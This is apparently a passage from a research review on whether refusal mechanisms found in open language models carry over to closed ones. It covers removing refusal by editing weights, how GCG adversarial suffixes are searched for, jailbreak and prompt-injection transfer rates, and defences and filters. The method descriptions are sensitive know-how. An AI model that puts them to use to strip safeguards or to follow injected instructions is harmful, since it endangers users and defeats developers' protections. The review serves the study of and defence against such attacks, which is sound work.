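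OpenAI uses a method it calls deliberative alignment, which teaches a model the text of a written safety policy and trains it to reason over that policy before answering. A model that refuses because it has worked out that a rule applies might depend less on a single direction in its activations. The closest open models for testing this are the two gpt-oss models, which OpenAI released in 2025 and also trained with deliberative alignment.

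Marbut, Wheeler and Olson (2026), in *Decomposing Refusal Steering in Mixture-of-Experts Models*, tested the smaller gpt-oss model, which has 20 billion parameters, on 100 harmful requests from JailbreakBench. Subtracting one direction raised the share of requests it answered from 10% to 94%. The same subtraction raised the share from 0% to 66% when a short system prompt told the model to refuse harmful requests, and from 0% to 83% with a longer safety prompt. They judged the answers with another language model, which agreed with human raters 85% of the time. System prompts therefore protected gpt-oss much less than they protected Llama-2 70B against Arditi's edit.

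The same experiments may explain why system prompts help at all. Marbut and colleagues derived a direction from the output of a single expert, at the layer and token position where the full direction had worked best. In gpt-oss, this recovered 69% of the full effect with no system prompt but only 16% with the longer safety prompt. They suggest that the experts store the refusals a model learned in training and that attention adds those specified in a system prompt, but they did not isolate attention to test this. If they are right, a closed model with a long system prompt may refuse through both the experts and attention.

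*Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) reports a very different result for the same model. In an appendix, a single direction reversed only 4% of gpt-oss-20b's refusals on requests held back for testing. The results may differ because of how each study chose its direction and where it intervened. Marbut and colleagues searched over layers and positions for the most effective vector, and a less thorough search can miss one that works. At least one vector does seem to work in gpt-oss-20b, but failing to find one in another model would be weak evidence that none exists.

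Reblitz-Richardson also found that gpt-oss's refusals depend on the content of its reasoning. When he began its reasoning with text arguing that a benign request was harmful, it refused all 7 requests. When the inserted text argued that a harmful request was acceptable, it complied with 6 out of 10, and with 5 out of 10 in a repeat. The samples are very small, but the results agree with Yang's finding that reasoning can lead to a refusal or undo it.

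Marbut and colleagues write that gpt-oss can reasonably be expected to share key alignment properties with OpenAI's closed models, but they did not test this. The shared training method supports their expectation. However, OpenAI knew that anyone would be able to edit gpt-oss and may have trained it differently for that reason. Gpt-oss is also much smaller than a frontier model.

The open models OLMo-3 7B and Llama-3.1 8B also differ in what their refusals respond to, and a closed model could resemble either one. Reblitz-Richardson swapped parts of the activations between matched pairs of requests and measured how much of the change in refusal came through the part that represents moral content. In OLMo this was 24%, compared with 66% for the model's judgements of right and wrong, and most of that 24% was a narrow signal of harm. In Llama the figures were 85% for refusal and 79% for judgements.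 Removing the refusal direction lowered Llama's accuracy on moral judgements from 75% to 60% but hardly changed OLMo's. The sample for OLMo was only 42 pairs, and Reblitz-Richardson does not claim to know whether the difference comes from training, design or something else.

### Gemma and other recent releases

Google describes Gemma as built from the same research and technology as its closed Gemini models, so Gemma is the obvious open model to compare with Gemini, but the two may not receive the same safety training. The only Gemma models in Arditi's sample were from the first generation, and later generations are harder to alter by the same method.

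Young (2026), in *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?*, compared older and newer releases of open models. ("Abliteration" commonly means removing refusal by editing weights.) Young tested each model on 972 harmful prompts with reasoning switched off, and an automatic judge decided which replies were refusals. The table gives the share of prompts refused in the four main pairs, whose models have 22 to 32 billion parameters. "Simple" removes one difference-in-means direction, tuned by automatic search. "Refined" also removes one direction, but in a way meant to better preserve the rest of the weights. "Broad" adjusts each weight matrix, without looking for a direction, until the model processes harmful requests much as it does harmless ones.

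| Model | Unedited | Simple | Refined | Broad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 27B | 88.3% | 73.8% | 45.2% | 26.6% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 89.3% | 90.1% | 40.4% | 0.6% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 76.8% | 47.4% | 3.9% | 6.1% |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 89.9% | 74.3% | 14.0% | 40.4% |
| OLMo-2 32B | 83.2% | 33.5% | 3.6% | 13.3% |
| Olmo-3.1 32B | 84.1% | 68.3% | 65.0% | 10.8% |
| Mistral Small (2024) | 55.7% | 32.8% | 6.9% | 4.9% |
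| Mistral Small 3.2 | 73.6% | 28.5% | 4.0% | 4.2% |

The simple method of removing a direction didn't reduce refusal in Gemma 4 31B, but the broad edit almost eliminated it. This is partly because both Gemma generations and both OLMo models rescale each component's output before adding it to the residual stream, which lets some of the direction back in after an edit to the weights. When Young corrected the refined method for this, refusals in Gemma 4 fell by another 19.9 points, but its scores on five capability tests fell by an average of 21.4 points. So Gemma 4 probably has a direction that strongly affects refusal, but researchers can't remove it without reducing the model's capabilities.

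Young found no general trend towards harder removal. Simple and refined removal became much less effective in OLMo but stayed about as effective in Mistral, and the broad edit became more effective in Gemma but less effective in Qwen. Young edited each large model only once per method, and repeat runs on two smaller models varied so much that a difference of less than about 26 points between two large models could be chance. The limits of the search also mattered, because each method had 100 attempts and Young kept only edits that changed the model's behaviour on harmless requests very little. Other people have published edited versions of Qwen3.8 27B and Olmo-3.1 32B that refused 1.4% and 0.7% of the same prompts.

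Someone has cut refusal to 4% or less in the newer model of every pair, usually with little loss of ability. This is good evidence that refusal remains easy to remove in open models released up to August 2026. The evidence that one direction controls refusal is more mixed in these models than in the 13 models in Arditi's study, because removing one direction with a refined method still left Gemma 4 refusing 40% of prompts and Olmo-3.1 refusing 65%.

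The mix of requests that models refuse has also changed. The unedited Gemma 4 refused 27 percentage points more of the 200 malicious-code prompts than Gemma 2 did, and slightly fewer of the other prompts. For Qwen3.8, the increase on code prompts was 43 points. Arditi's test sets predate this shift, which probably reflects developers' growing concern about hacking.

### Training a model to withstand removal

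A developer who knows that attackers look for a refusal direction can train a model to refuse without one. Neither method that developers used on Arditi's 13 models is designed to resist ablation.

*Beyond Surface Alignment* (2025) describes training in which researchers ablate the refusal direction at random, so the model must learn to rebuild its refusals. In a review of such defences, Young reports that this kind of training reduces attack success by about 95%. In another experiment that Young cites, training against ablation cut the attack's success rate on Llama-3 8B from 53% to 10%. Fine-tuning on longer refusals, which spread the refusal over more of the reply, limited the drop in refusals to 10 points, compared with 70 to 80 points in models without it.

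These defences work against the attack they were designed for, so a closed model trained this way could well be an exception to Arditi's result. It is less clear how long they hold against other attacks. Young cites a test in which an attacker tried 96 single-layer edits on versions of Llama-3.1 8B with defences against fine-tuning. The best edit succeeded on 79% to 98% of requests, compared with 99% for the undefended model. In one 7-billion-parameter model, adversarial safety training moved the refusal signal to an earlier layer, but the signal still occupied few dimensions.

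Some training changes what a safe response looks like. "Circuit breakers", for example, disrupt a model's internal states when it begins to produce harmful output. According to *Beyond Surface Alignment*, a model trained this way relies less on refusal and sometimes suppresses only the harmful part of its answer. Such a model might be safe without having a strong refusal direction, and a researcher who counted refusals would misjudge its safety.

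Developers of closed models rarely publish their full training recipes, so outsiders can't tell which of these methods they use. Young found that some newer open models resist removal of a direction, but did not establish whether developers had trained them to do so.

### Filters around the model

The experiments above all tested the language model alone, with at most a system prompt. The public usually uses a closed model through a deployed system, where filters may produce some of the refusals.

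A separate filter can hide how often the model itself refuses. Suppose, for illustration, that a model refuses 90% of harmful requests and a filter blocks 80% of all harmful requests, whatever the model does. Users would see 98% refused. If the model refused only 50%, they would still see 90% refused. If someone inside the company removed the model's refusals completely, the system would still block 80%. So a few directions could control refusal in the model even if a test of the whole product suggested otherwise.

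Open-model findings can still be right about the internals of a closed model that has filters, but the filters change which findings matter. If refusal is easy to remove, that is a serious risk when someone steals the weights, because the thief does not have to run the filters. A customer's requests do pass through the filters, which can make the model's own weakness irrelevant. Filters also skew what outside researchers can observe, because the requests that reach the model are the ones the filters scored as least suspicious.

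## How often attack strings built on open models work on closed ones

Customers can send a closed model any text, even though they cannot ablate a direction in it, so researchers have built attack strings on open models and tried them on closed ones. Published success rates range from 0% to nearly 100%. Much of that variation comes from the age of the closed model, and some of the rest comes from how researchers counted successes.

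### How the search works

Most of this work builds on a method called greedy coordinate gradient (GCG), which Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*. GCG adds a suffix of 20 tokens to a harmful request and searches for the suffix that makes the model most likely to open its reply by agreeing. A model that has begun by agreeing usually goes on to answer. The search tries to make this quantity as small as possible:

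L(x) = −log p(t | x)

Here x is the request with the suffix attached, t is an opening line that accepts the request, and p(t | x) is the probability that the model begins its reply with t. L is 4.6 if that probability is 1% and 0.7 if it is 50%.

GCG starts from an arbitrary suffix and changes one token at a time. With a vocabulary of about 32,000 tokens, a 20-token suffix has about 640,000 possible changes, too many to test at every step. GCG therefore uses the gradient of L, which gives a rough estimate of how much each change would lower L, to shortlist 256 replacements for each position. It then draws 512 changes at random from the shortlists, runs the model on each, and keeps the one with the lowest L. Zou and colleagues repeated this for 500 steps. To find one suffix that worked on many requests and several models, they searched for a suffix that lowered the total L over 25 requests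 on two or four models.

Computing the gradient requires the model's weights, because it means working backwards through every layer. Someone who can only query a closed model has to search for attack strings on an open model and hope that they also work on the closed one.

The gradient may matter less than the ability to measure L. Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr (2026), in *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments*, replaced the gradient's shortlist with randomly chosen tokens. The random version succeeded about 33% of the time on the open model Qwen3 4B, compared with about 25% for the standard attack. But to measure L, an attacker still has to see the probability the model assigns to a given opening, and some closed interfaces do not show this.

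### The first transfer rates

Zou and colleagues built their suffixes on Vicuna and Guanaco, two families of open models with 7 and 13 billion parameters. They then tested the suffixes on 388 harmful requests that the search had not used. The closed models were OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, Google's PaLM-2 and two versions of Anthropic's Claude. The headline success rates were 87.9% for GPT-3.5, 53.6% for GPT-4, 66% for PaLM-2 and 2.1% for Claude 2. The paper's detailed results give slightly lower figures for the two GPT models:

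| What the model received | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Claude 1 | Claude 2 | PaLM-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The request alone | 1.8% | 8.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| With the better of two suffixes from Vicuna | 34.3% | 34.5% | 2.6% | 0.0% | 31.7% |
| With one suffix from Vicuna and Guanaco | 47.4% | 29.1% | 37.6% | 1.8% | 36.1% |
| Success with any of four suffixes | 86.6% | 46.9% | 47.9% | 2.1% | 66.0% |

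The headline rates use the most generous count, in which an attack succeeds if any of the four suffixes works. The fourth suffix was the other three joined together. A single suffix worked on GPT-4 about a third of the time. The 2.1% for Claude 2 is about eight requests out of 388.

PaLM-2 also had more chances to comply than the other models. Zou and colleagues collected eight replies from it for each attack and counted a success if any of them complied. If each reply complies independently with probability q, the chance that at least one of the eight complies is 1 − (1 − q)⁸. A q of only 5.4% is enough to produce a 36.1% success rate. The share of individual replies that complied could therefore be from about 5% to 36%, depending on how concentrated the successes were on the same requests.

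They also found that attack success on models not used in the search rose for roughly the first half of the steps and then began to fall, by which point the loss L on the source models was barely improving. This looks like overfitting, so the best suffix for the open model is not necessarily the best one for other models.

GPT-3.5 was easy to attack in other ways too. One of the researchers spent at most 30 seconds rewording each request that had failed on it, and got nearly all of them answered. The GPT models were also linked to Vicuna, a model used to build the strings, because Vicuna's developers had trained it on ChatGPT's answers.

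### Inconsistent transfer among open models

The 2023 results led many people to believe that these strings work on almost any model. Meade, Patel and Reddy (2024) tested this on 13 open models from several developers in *Universal Adversarial Triggers Are Not Universal*. They repeated Zou's three setups, made three suffixes with each, and measured how much each suffix raised the share of harmful replies. Their requests were more varied than the original instructions, 25 of which contain the word "bomb". They judged replies with Llama Guard, an earlier version of the classifier that Arditi and colleagues used, instead of phrase matching.

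The suffixes often worked on MPT-7B and Guanaco 7B. Gemma 7B, Llama-2 7B and one version of Starling 7B showed no increase in attack success, averaged over the three suffixes. Suffixes built on either Llama-2 7B or Llama-2 13B did not work on the other.

Transfer varied most clearly with how developers had taught the models to refuse. Almost no suffixes transferred to the six of the 13 models that had safety training by preference optimization. Even suffixes built directly on those models often failed, with an average gain of only 4 percentage points on Llama-2 13B. Models that had learned to refuse by fine-tuning on examples could be broken in fewer search steps and by more suffixes from other models.

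Meade and colleagues also made a copy of Llama-2 7B Chat by fine-tuning the base model on the chat model's answers. Without an attack, the copy gave harmful replies to 0.2% of requests across five benchmarks, compared with 0% for the original. With an attack suffix added, the copy gave harmful replies much more often than the original. So two models that refuse the same requests without an attack can differ greatly in how easily a string overcomes the refusal.

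Meade and colleagues' result suggests that attack strings should rarely transfer to closed models such as GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which have also had preference optimization. But Meade and colleagues reproduced the transfer to GPT-3.5 and saw little transfer to GPT-4. They did not rely on either result, because OpenAI could have patched the models against known strings and outsiders do not know what filters and system prompts surround them.

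They measured resistance to only one attack and limited each search to 24 hours. GCG's results also vary widely, even on the model it attacks directly. According to *Sockpuppetting* (2026), published success rates for direct GCG attacks on Llama-2 7B include 88%, 68%, 43%, 33% and 23.7%. A 20-point difference between two transfer studies may therefore come from the implementation.

### From GPT-4 to Claude

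Andriushchenko, Croce and Flammarion (2024), in *Jailbreaking Leading Safety-Aligned LLMs with Simple Adaptive Attacks*, got past the preference-optimized models that had resisted GCG. They combined a handwritten prompt with a suffix found by random search, and reported 100% success on all three sizes of Llama-2 and on Gemma 7B. The random search needs no gradient, only the probability of the first word of the reply. OpenAI's interface showed the probabilities of the 20 most likely tokens at each position, so the researchers could build a suffix on GPT-4 directly.

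Anthropic's interface showed no probabilities, so they sent Claude the handwritten prompt with the GPT-4 suffix. They tried each of 50 harmful requests several times and counted a success when GPT-4, as judge, gave a reply the highest score.

| Model | Success with the attack built on GPT-4 |
|---|---|
| Claude 2.0 | 100% |
| Claude 2.1 | 0% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 98% |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 100% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 0% |
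| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 96% |

Anthropic released the three Claude 3 models as one generation, but the same attack succeeded on almost every request to two of them and on none of the 50 requests to the third. Zero successes in 50 is compatible with a true rate of up to about 6%, which is still far below the rate on the other two. A result for one closed model is therefore a poor guide even to others of the same generation.

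Andriushchenko and colleagues reached a 100% attack success rate on Claude 3 Opus as well, so the model was not robust in general. They did this with a feature of Anthropic's interface that let them write the first words of the model's reply.

These figures describe transfer from one closed model to another, so they are only indirect evidence about open models. The suffix may also have contributed little, since the handwritten prompt alone reached 100% on GPT-3.5 Turbo and 28% on GPT-4 Turbo. A persuasive prompt in plain English can work on two models that share no unusual weakness.

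### Prompt injection in 2026

The most careful recent transfer test, by Hofer and colleagues, studied indirect prompt injection, in which a third party hides instructions in a document or email that an AI agent (a model that can use tools) reads while it works for someone else. They tested whether agents would carry out the hidden instructions, for example by sending an email that the user had not asked for, not whether models refuse harmful requests. A model could be very good at refusing to explain how to make a weapon and still send the email, because the email itself may be harmless.

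One study used GCG to build attack strings on Qwen3 4B and placed them before and after the hidden instruction. Some strings targeted a single task, and others had to work across many. To test transfer, the study chose 20 combinations of a user's task and an attacker's goal, kept only strings that had worked at least once on Qwen3 4B, and ran each one six times on seven other models.

| Target model | Strings for one task | Strings for many tasks |
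|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B (source) | 61.3% | 47.5% |
| Qwen3 32B | 24.7% | 36.0% |
| Qwen3 235B | 24.4% | 29.6% |
| Qwen3 235B Thinking | 21.7% | 22.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1.9% | 7.7% |
| GPT-5, GPT-5-mini, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | under 2% each | under 2% each |

Within the Qwen family, the strings kept roughly a third to three quarters of their effect, even on a model with almost 60 times as many parameters. Outside the family they nearly always failed, with a partial exception for Gemini. The within-family result contrasts with that of Meade and colleagues, who found that strings did not transfer even between two sizes of Llama-2. The two studies used different models and different tasks, so it is hard to know which explains the difference.

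Hofer and colleagues measured success by checking whether the email had been sent or the money transferred, so their results didn't depend on a judge interpreting replies correctly. They tested only strings that had worked on the source model, so the success rates would be lower for an arbitrary string from the search.

The rates are low partly because GPT-5 resists injection in general. A stronger attack, in which GPT-5 wrote injections in plain English and revised them based on the target's responses, succeeded in about 5% of attempts on GPT-5 and about 45% on Qwen3 4B. A closed model that so rarely yields to an attack aimed directly at it will also rarely yield to a string built on another model, whether or not the two models have anything in common.

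### Harmful requests on newer closed models

For refusal itself, recent results are more mixed. In *TAO-Attack* (2026), a suffix built on Vicuna 7B with an improved version of GCG had an 82% success rate on GPT-3.5 Turbo. Success rates on GPT-4 Turbo and two versions of Google's Gemini Flash were low, though higher than those of earlier methods. *SALSA* (2026) compares methods that train one language model to write suffixes for others. With 100 suffixes for each request, an existing generator reached 98% on GPT-3.5 Turbo and 22% on GPT-4o. If at least one of 100 independent tries succeeds 22% of the time, each try could succeed as rarely as one time in 400. GPT-3.5 remains easy to attack with strings from open models three years after Zou's study. Papers still often use it as a target, which keeps the reported averages high.

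The attacks that still work on newer closed models are mostly readable text rather than strings of odd tokens. *LLM-Agnostic Semantic Representation Attack* (2026) compares nine methods that need no access to the target's weights. On OpenAI's GPT-4.1, they succeeded on between 4% and 47% of requests. On GPT-5, seven never succeeded, one succeeded 1.7% of the time, and the best reached 18.7%. The paper attributes the low rates mainly to commercial platforms' filters on model output. Filters may be the main cause, but OpenAI supplies both models, so filters can explain the drop from GPT-4.1 to GPT-5 only if GPT-5's are stricter. Better training of GPT-5 itself would explain the drop equally well.

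*ContextualJailbreak* (2026) reports a more successful approach, which hides the request at the end of an invented conversation. The paper searched for attacks against gpt-oss-120b, the larger gpt-oss model, then tested the 40 that received the highest possible harm score, unchanged, on several closed models. Across GPT-4o-mini, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash, 76.7% of attempts produced harmful content. That average implies a success rate of at least 30% on GPT-5, even if every attack worked on the other two models. Across two Claude models, the success rate was 16.2%.

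This is the best evidence of recent transfer from an open model to closed ones on harmful requests, but it needs several qualifications. The 40 attacks were the best of a much larger number. gpt-oss-120b scored the replies, and the search had developed the attacks on that same model, so any blind spot in it could affect both the search and the scoring. Counting only replies with the maximum harm score lowers the rates to 22.5% for the OpenAI and Google models and 6.2% for Claude.

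Strings of odd tokens often fail to transfer between open models too. *AnchorRep* (Wertheizer, Himelstein and colleagues, 2026) tested 2,000 GCG strings from 20 source models on an undefended Mistral 7B, and 36% worked. In a second test, with HarmBench requests and five source models, the rate was 11.8% on Mistral and 5.3% across five open targets. Low transfer to GPT-5 alone is therefore not a sign that closed models work differently.

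### Judges, filters and patches

Most of these rates depend on a judge, and judges can score the same replies very differently. *On the Safety of Open-Sourced Large Language Models* (Zhang, Guo and colleagues, 2023) scored GCG suffixes on four open models in two ways. One method counted an attack as successful if the reply contained no refusal words, and the other if a separate language model classified the reply as harmful.

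| Model | No refusal words | Classified as harmful |
|---|---|---|
| Vicuna 7B | 73.5% | 76.9% |
| ChatGLM2 6B | 62.5% | 21.0% |
| Marcoroni 7B | 95.4% | 49.6% |
| Llama-2 7B (LoRA version) | 94.8% | 40.6% |

On three of the four models, word matching gave a rate two to three times as high, because a reply without refusal phrases can still be off topic or confused. Word matching can also give too low a rate. When Zhang and colleagues asked Vicuna to begin by agreeing, 87% of its replies were harmful, but only 28% contained no refusal phrases, because models often add a disclaimer and still answer in full.

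According to Meade and colleagues, Zou's study used word matching to score attacks. This probably inflates its success rates for closed models, but nobody can now say by how much because OpenAI has since changed its models.

More careful scoring can change which model looks safer. *Strong but Brittle* (2025) reports both a success rate and a harm score for attacks that exploit the way reasoning models think before they answer. One of these attacks succeeded less often on GPT-5 than on the smaller GPT-5.4-nano (33% against 46%), but GPT-5's replies had a higher average harm score (19.8 against 14.3).

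*Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models* (2025) generated 10,000 suffixes per source model and used a Llama-3 70B judge that agreed with people 98.65% of the time. An error of that size hardly matters for a rate of 50%, but it could account for most of a rate of 1% or 2%, such as Zou's figure for Claude 2. Wertheizer and colleagues checked flagged replies by hand and rejected those that engaged with the request on the surface but contained nothing anyone could act on.

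Filters and patches lower the success rates. Zou and colleagues noticed that Claude's chat interface, but not its API, seemed to block some requests before the model saw them. They also sent their results to OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic before publication, and expected their published examples to stop working. According to an account by JailbreakBench's maintainers in *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025), the success rate of their GCG strings on GPT models fell after they released the strings, probably because OpenAI had patched the models. It was about 5% when they measured it on 5 June 2024.

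A patch of this kind could leave how the model refuses unchanged and only add a filter for strings of odd tokens, which are easy to recognise because they look so unlike ordinary writing. The same suffix's success rate could then fall from 50% one month to 5% the next without any change to the model's weights.

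## Whether transfer shows a shared mechanism

The success of some suffixes on closed models suggests an argument about how those models refuse:

- In open models, suffixes work by suppressing the refusal direction.
- Some suffixes built on open models also work on closed models.
- So closed models have a refusal direction too.

The transfer experiments support the claim about closed models, at least for older ones such as GPT-3.5. The claim about open models is well supported for strings of odd tokens but less so for other attacks. Even if both claims are true, they don't show that open and closed models share a refusal mechanism, because the same suffix could defeat a model that refuses in a different way.

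### What a suffix does inside an open model

Arditi and colleagues examined one suffix that gets past refusal in Qwen 1.8B. They took 128 harmful requests that the model refused and ran each one alone, with the suffix, and with a random string of the same length. At the last token before the reply, they measured how closely the activation aligned with the refusal direction. The similarity was very high for the harmful requests alone and stayed high with the random string, but with the suffix it fell to about the level of harmless requests.

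The eight attention heads that normally write most strongly along the refusal direction usually attend to the request, which contains the harmful content. With the suffix in place, they attended to the suffix instead and wrote much less along the direction.

Arditi and colleagues note that this analysis covers one small model and one suffix, and they cite earlier work in which suffixes hardly changed a model's internal representation of harmfulness. The two results are compatible if recognising harm and deciding to refuse are separate steps and the suffix disrupts the link between them. *Understanding Refusal in Language Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) offers some support for this. In that study, suffix tokens suppressed the features linked to refusal, and forcing the features linked to harm to stay active had less effect when this suppression was stronger. GCG failed on both models,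 so the study used suffixes from an existing collection.

Ben-Tov, Geva and Sharif (2025), in *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers*, studied many more suffixes. They built 1,200 on Gemma 2 2B, each for a single request, and tried them on 741 harmful instructions. They then took 1,000 successful attacks and blocked attention from the suffix to the formatting tokens just before the reply, where Arditi's group looked for the refusal direction. This stopped nearly all of the attacks, while blocking attention from the suffix to later parts of the text stopped only some.

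The suffix seems to do more than get the model to begin with "Sure". When Ben-Tov and colleagues wrote an agreeable opening for the model, blocking the same path still stopped more than 60% of attacks for most suffixes. They also ran the test in reverse on 300 pairs of failed and successful attacks. Copying the attention output at the formatting tokens from the successful attack into the failed one made most of the failed attacks succeed.

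These experiments show where a suffix acts, though not that it acts through the refusal direction. The direct evidence for that comes from *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models*. The researchers ran GCG 100 times on each of 100 harmful requests, which produced 10,000 suffixes for each of four open models. They tried every suffix on the 99 requests it was not built for, and for each combination they measured the suffix's "push":

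push = a · v − a′ · v

Here v is the refusal direction, a is the activation at the end of the request alone, and a′ is the activation with the suffix attached. If the activation's component along v is 9 without the suffix and 4 with it, the push is 5. A larger push made success more likely in all four models. The table shows the size of this effect for a typical suffix and request, calculated from the study's regression coefficients.

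| Model | Chance of success, average push | Chance with push one standard deviation larger | Variation explained by the measured factors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B | 2.9% | 39% | 69% |
| Vicuna 13B | 0.7% | 19% | 50% |
| Llama-2 7B | 0.06% | 2.1% | 59% |
| Llama-3.2 1B | 0.14% | 0.4% | 19% |

Other measured factors are how strongly the request activates the refusal direction before any suffix is added, and how far the suffix moves the activation at right angles to that direction. Push had the largest effect in every model except Vicuna, where the request's initial activation of the refusal direction mattered more. The similarity in meaning between two requests hardly helped to predict whether a suffix for one would work on the other.

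This correlation doesn't show that the push causes the success. Researchers choose the refusal direction because activation along it controls refusal, so that activation would probably drop in any successful jailbreak, whatever the mechanism. The researchers therefore changed GCG's search on Llama-3.2 1B to reward a larger push. The success rate rose from 1.4% to 2.1% in the best of six settings and fell to about 1% in two others. Rewarding movement at right angles to the refusal direction helped about as much, raising the rate from 1.5% to 2.7%, although this test used far fewer suffixes. If suffixes worked only through the refusal direction, the second reward should not have helped.

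In another test, Vicuna reworded each request ten times. Wordings that activated the refusal direction more strongly were harder to attack, but only slightly. The correlation was −0.08 in Qwen and −0.18 in Llama-3.2, where it accounts for about 3% of the variation.

The refusal direction is an important part of how GCG suffixes work in small open models, but probably not all of it. The evidence covers other attacks less well. Ben-Tov and colleagues found that successful GCG suffixes influenced the final formatting tokens more than 1.5 times as strongly as handwritten jailbreaks did. Most attacks that still work on newer closed models use readable text, so the attacks whose internal mechanisms researchers understand best are mostly not the ones that succeed there.

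### Identical outputs from different activations

A suffix is text, so whether it works depends only on how a model turns input into output. Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Adversarial Transfer*, show what follows from this with a simple proof. Take a network that converts an input x into a list of activations φ(x) and computes its output as

f(x) = w · φ(x)

where w is a fixed list of weights. Now build a second network with activations Q⁻¹φ(x) and weights Qᵀw, where Q is any invertible matrix. Q cancels out, so the two networks give the same output for every input. Any attack through the input therefore works equally well on both.

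Attacks on the activations behave differently. Adding a vector δ to the activations changes the first network's output by w · δ and the second's by w · Qδ. If w = (1, 0) and Q swaps the two coordinates, adding (2, 0) raises the first network's output by 2 and leaves the second's unchanged. If Q is a random rotation in H dimensions, the strongest attack of a given size on the first network changes the second's output by about √(2/(πH)) times as much on average, and is as likely to push it the wrong way as the right way. For H = 4,096, the width of the residual stream in Llama-3 8B, this is about 1.2%.

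Gupta and colleagues found the same pattern in trained networks. They trained ten image classifiers that differed only in their random starting weights. Changes to the input images that fooled one classifier also fooled the others, while changes to the activations rarely did, except occasionally in the first layer. They then attacked eight language models by searching for 80 vectors to insert in place of word embeddings. The vectors mostly had no effect on other models with activations of the same length, but they transferred between models whose activations already lined up closely.

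String transfer therefore can't show that a closed model stores refusal along the same direction as Vicuna or Llama. The argument at the start of this section needs only a weaker claim, that the closed model has some refusal direction of its own. The second network in Gupta's proof does have such a direction, since removing the direction of its own weights would set its output to zero. But the proof considers only networks that differ by a change of coordinates. Real models can also differ in the way the invented models S and R did, where a single direction controlled refusal in S but not in R.

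### Transfer between similar open models

The proof shows that transfer need not depend on similar activations, but the two are related among real models. In *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025) tested 20 open models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families, with 0.5 to 70 billion parameters. They combined 33 kinds of jailbreak with 313 harmful requests to get 10,329 attacks, and collected ten replies to each attack from each model. GPT-4o-mini, given a standard scoring prompt, rated each reply from 0 to 1 for how much harmful help it gave. They defined an attack's strength on a model as the average of the ten scores and its success as the highest.

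To compare two models, they used 10,000 harmless prompts. For each prompt, they recorded the activation at the last token, 80% of the way through the layers, and found the 100 other prompts with the closest activations. They then measured how far the two models' lists of neighbours agreed:

similarity = neighbour pairs found in both models / neighbour pairs found in either model

Rotating a model's activations leaves every distance unchanged, so the measure does not detect differences in coordinates. If two of Gupta's networks differed only by a rotation, their similarity would be 1, even though a vector taken from one would be almost useless in the other.

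For each pair of models, Angell and colleagues measured how well an attack's strength on one model, the source, predicted its success on the other, the target. They estimated the probability that an attack that succeeded on the target had been stronger on the source than one that failed. The prediction was never poor between highly similar models, but it ranged from poor to good between less similar ones. Similarity and prediction quality were more closely related among models with at least 14 billion parameters, but only six of the 20 models are that large, and three of those are 70-billion-parameter Llamas.

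Models in the same family also share things other than similar activations, such as training data and safety training methods, so the correlation alone doesn't show that similarity causes transfer. Angell and colleagues therefore tried to create similarity by distillation, training one model (the student) to imitate another (the teacher). They paired models from different families and trained each student on its teacher's answers to 52,000 harmless instructions. To keep the students from losing their safety training, they mixed in refusals that each student had written earlier. No student saw a teacher's response to a harmful request.

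Distilling Gemma 2 27B into Qwen2.5 14B raised the similarity from 0.28 to 0.42. On average, the two models shared about 44 of every 100 neighbours before distillation and about 59 afterwards. In the other two pairs, Llama-3.1 8B distilled into Qwen2.5 7B and Qwen2.5 7B distilled into Llama-3.2 3B, the similarity rose by 0.10 to 0.12. Most of the increase came early in training. Distillation within a model family had almost no effect, perhaps because those models had already been trained on the same data.

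After training, jailbreaks that were strong on the student worked better on the teacher in all three pairs. This held for both the fixed set of attacks and new GCG suffixes built on the student. This is the best evidence that similar activations help attacks transfer, but it comes from only three pairs, each trained once. The measure also counts only attacks that are strong on the student, and training may have changed which attacks qualify. If a student became harder to attack, the attacks that still worked on it would be stronger in general and would do better on any target.

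All 20 models, including the targets, were open. To apply the result to GPT-4, one would have to assume that the same relationship between similarity and transfer holds there, and then infer similarity from transfer. That inference fails even among the open models, because some pairs with low similarity also had good transfer.

Angell and colleagues also measured similarity on harmless prompts, so that refusal mechanisms would not affect the score. A high score means that two models group ordinary requests in much the same way, but they could still have quite different mechanisms for refusing harmful ones.

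### Other reasons for success on closed models

The distillation result may explain some of the early transfer to OpenAI's models. Zou and colleagues built their suffixes on Vicuna, which had learned from ChatGPT's answers. If the suffixes transferred because of this relationship, their success gives little reason to expect that Claude or Gemini refuses in the same way as an open model. But the suffixes worked nearly as often on Google's PaLM-2, whose answers Vicuna had not learned from, although PaLM-2 had eight chances to comply with each request.

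In *Understanding and Enhancing the Transferability of Jailbreaking Attacks*, Lin, Li and colleagues (2025) built suffixes on Llama-2 7B, without using Vicuna, and sent them to a 2023 version of GPT-4. GPT-4 responded without a stock refusal phrase to 27% of the requests in one benchmark and 87% in another. Some transfer to GPT-4 therefore seems possible without distillation.

However, the 87% greatly overstates how much harmful help GPT-4 gave. A second judge rated the same replies for harm from 1 to 5, and the average was only 2.27. Assuming that average covers all the replies, it would mean about 32% were harmful if every reply had been either harmless (1) or as harmful as possible (5). The same calculation reduces the 27% to 20%. Angell and colleagues also encountered this problem and concluded that weak judges significantly overestimate transfer.

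Shared training data is another possible cause of transfer. Developers of open and closed models train on much of the same public text, and Gupta and colleagues argue that networks with similar data and objectives learn similar mappings from input to output even when their activations differ. An odd string might then have similar effects in both kinds of model because of how they learned to process text before refusal training.

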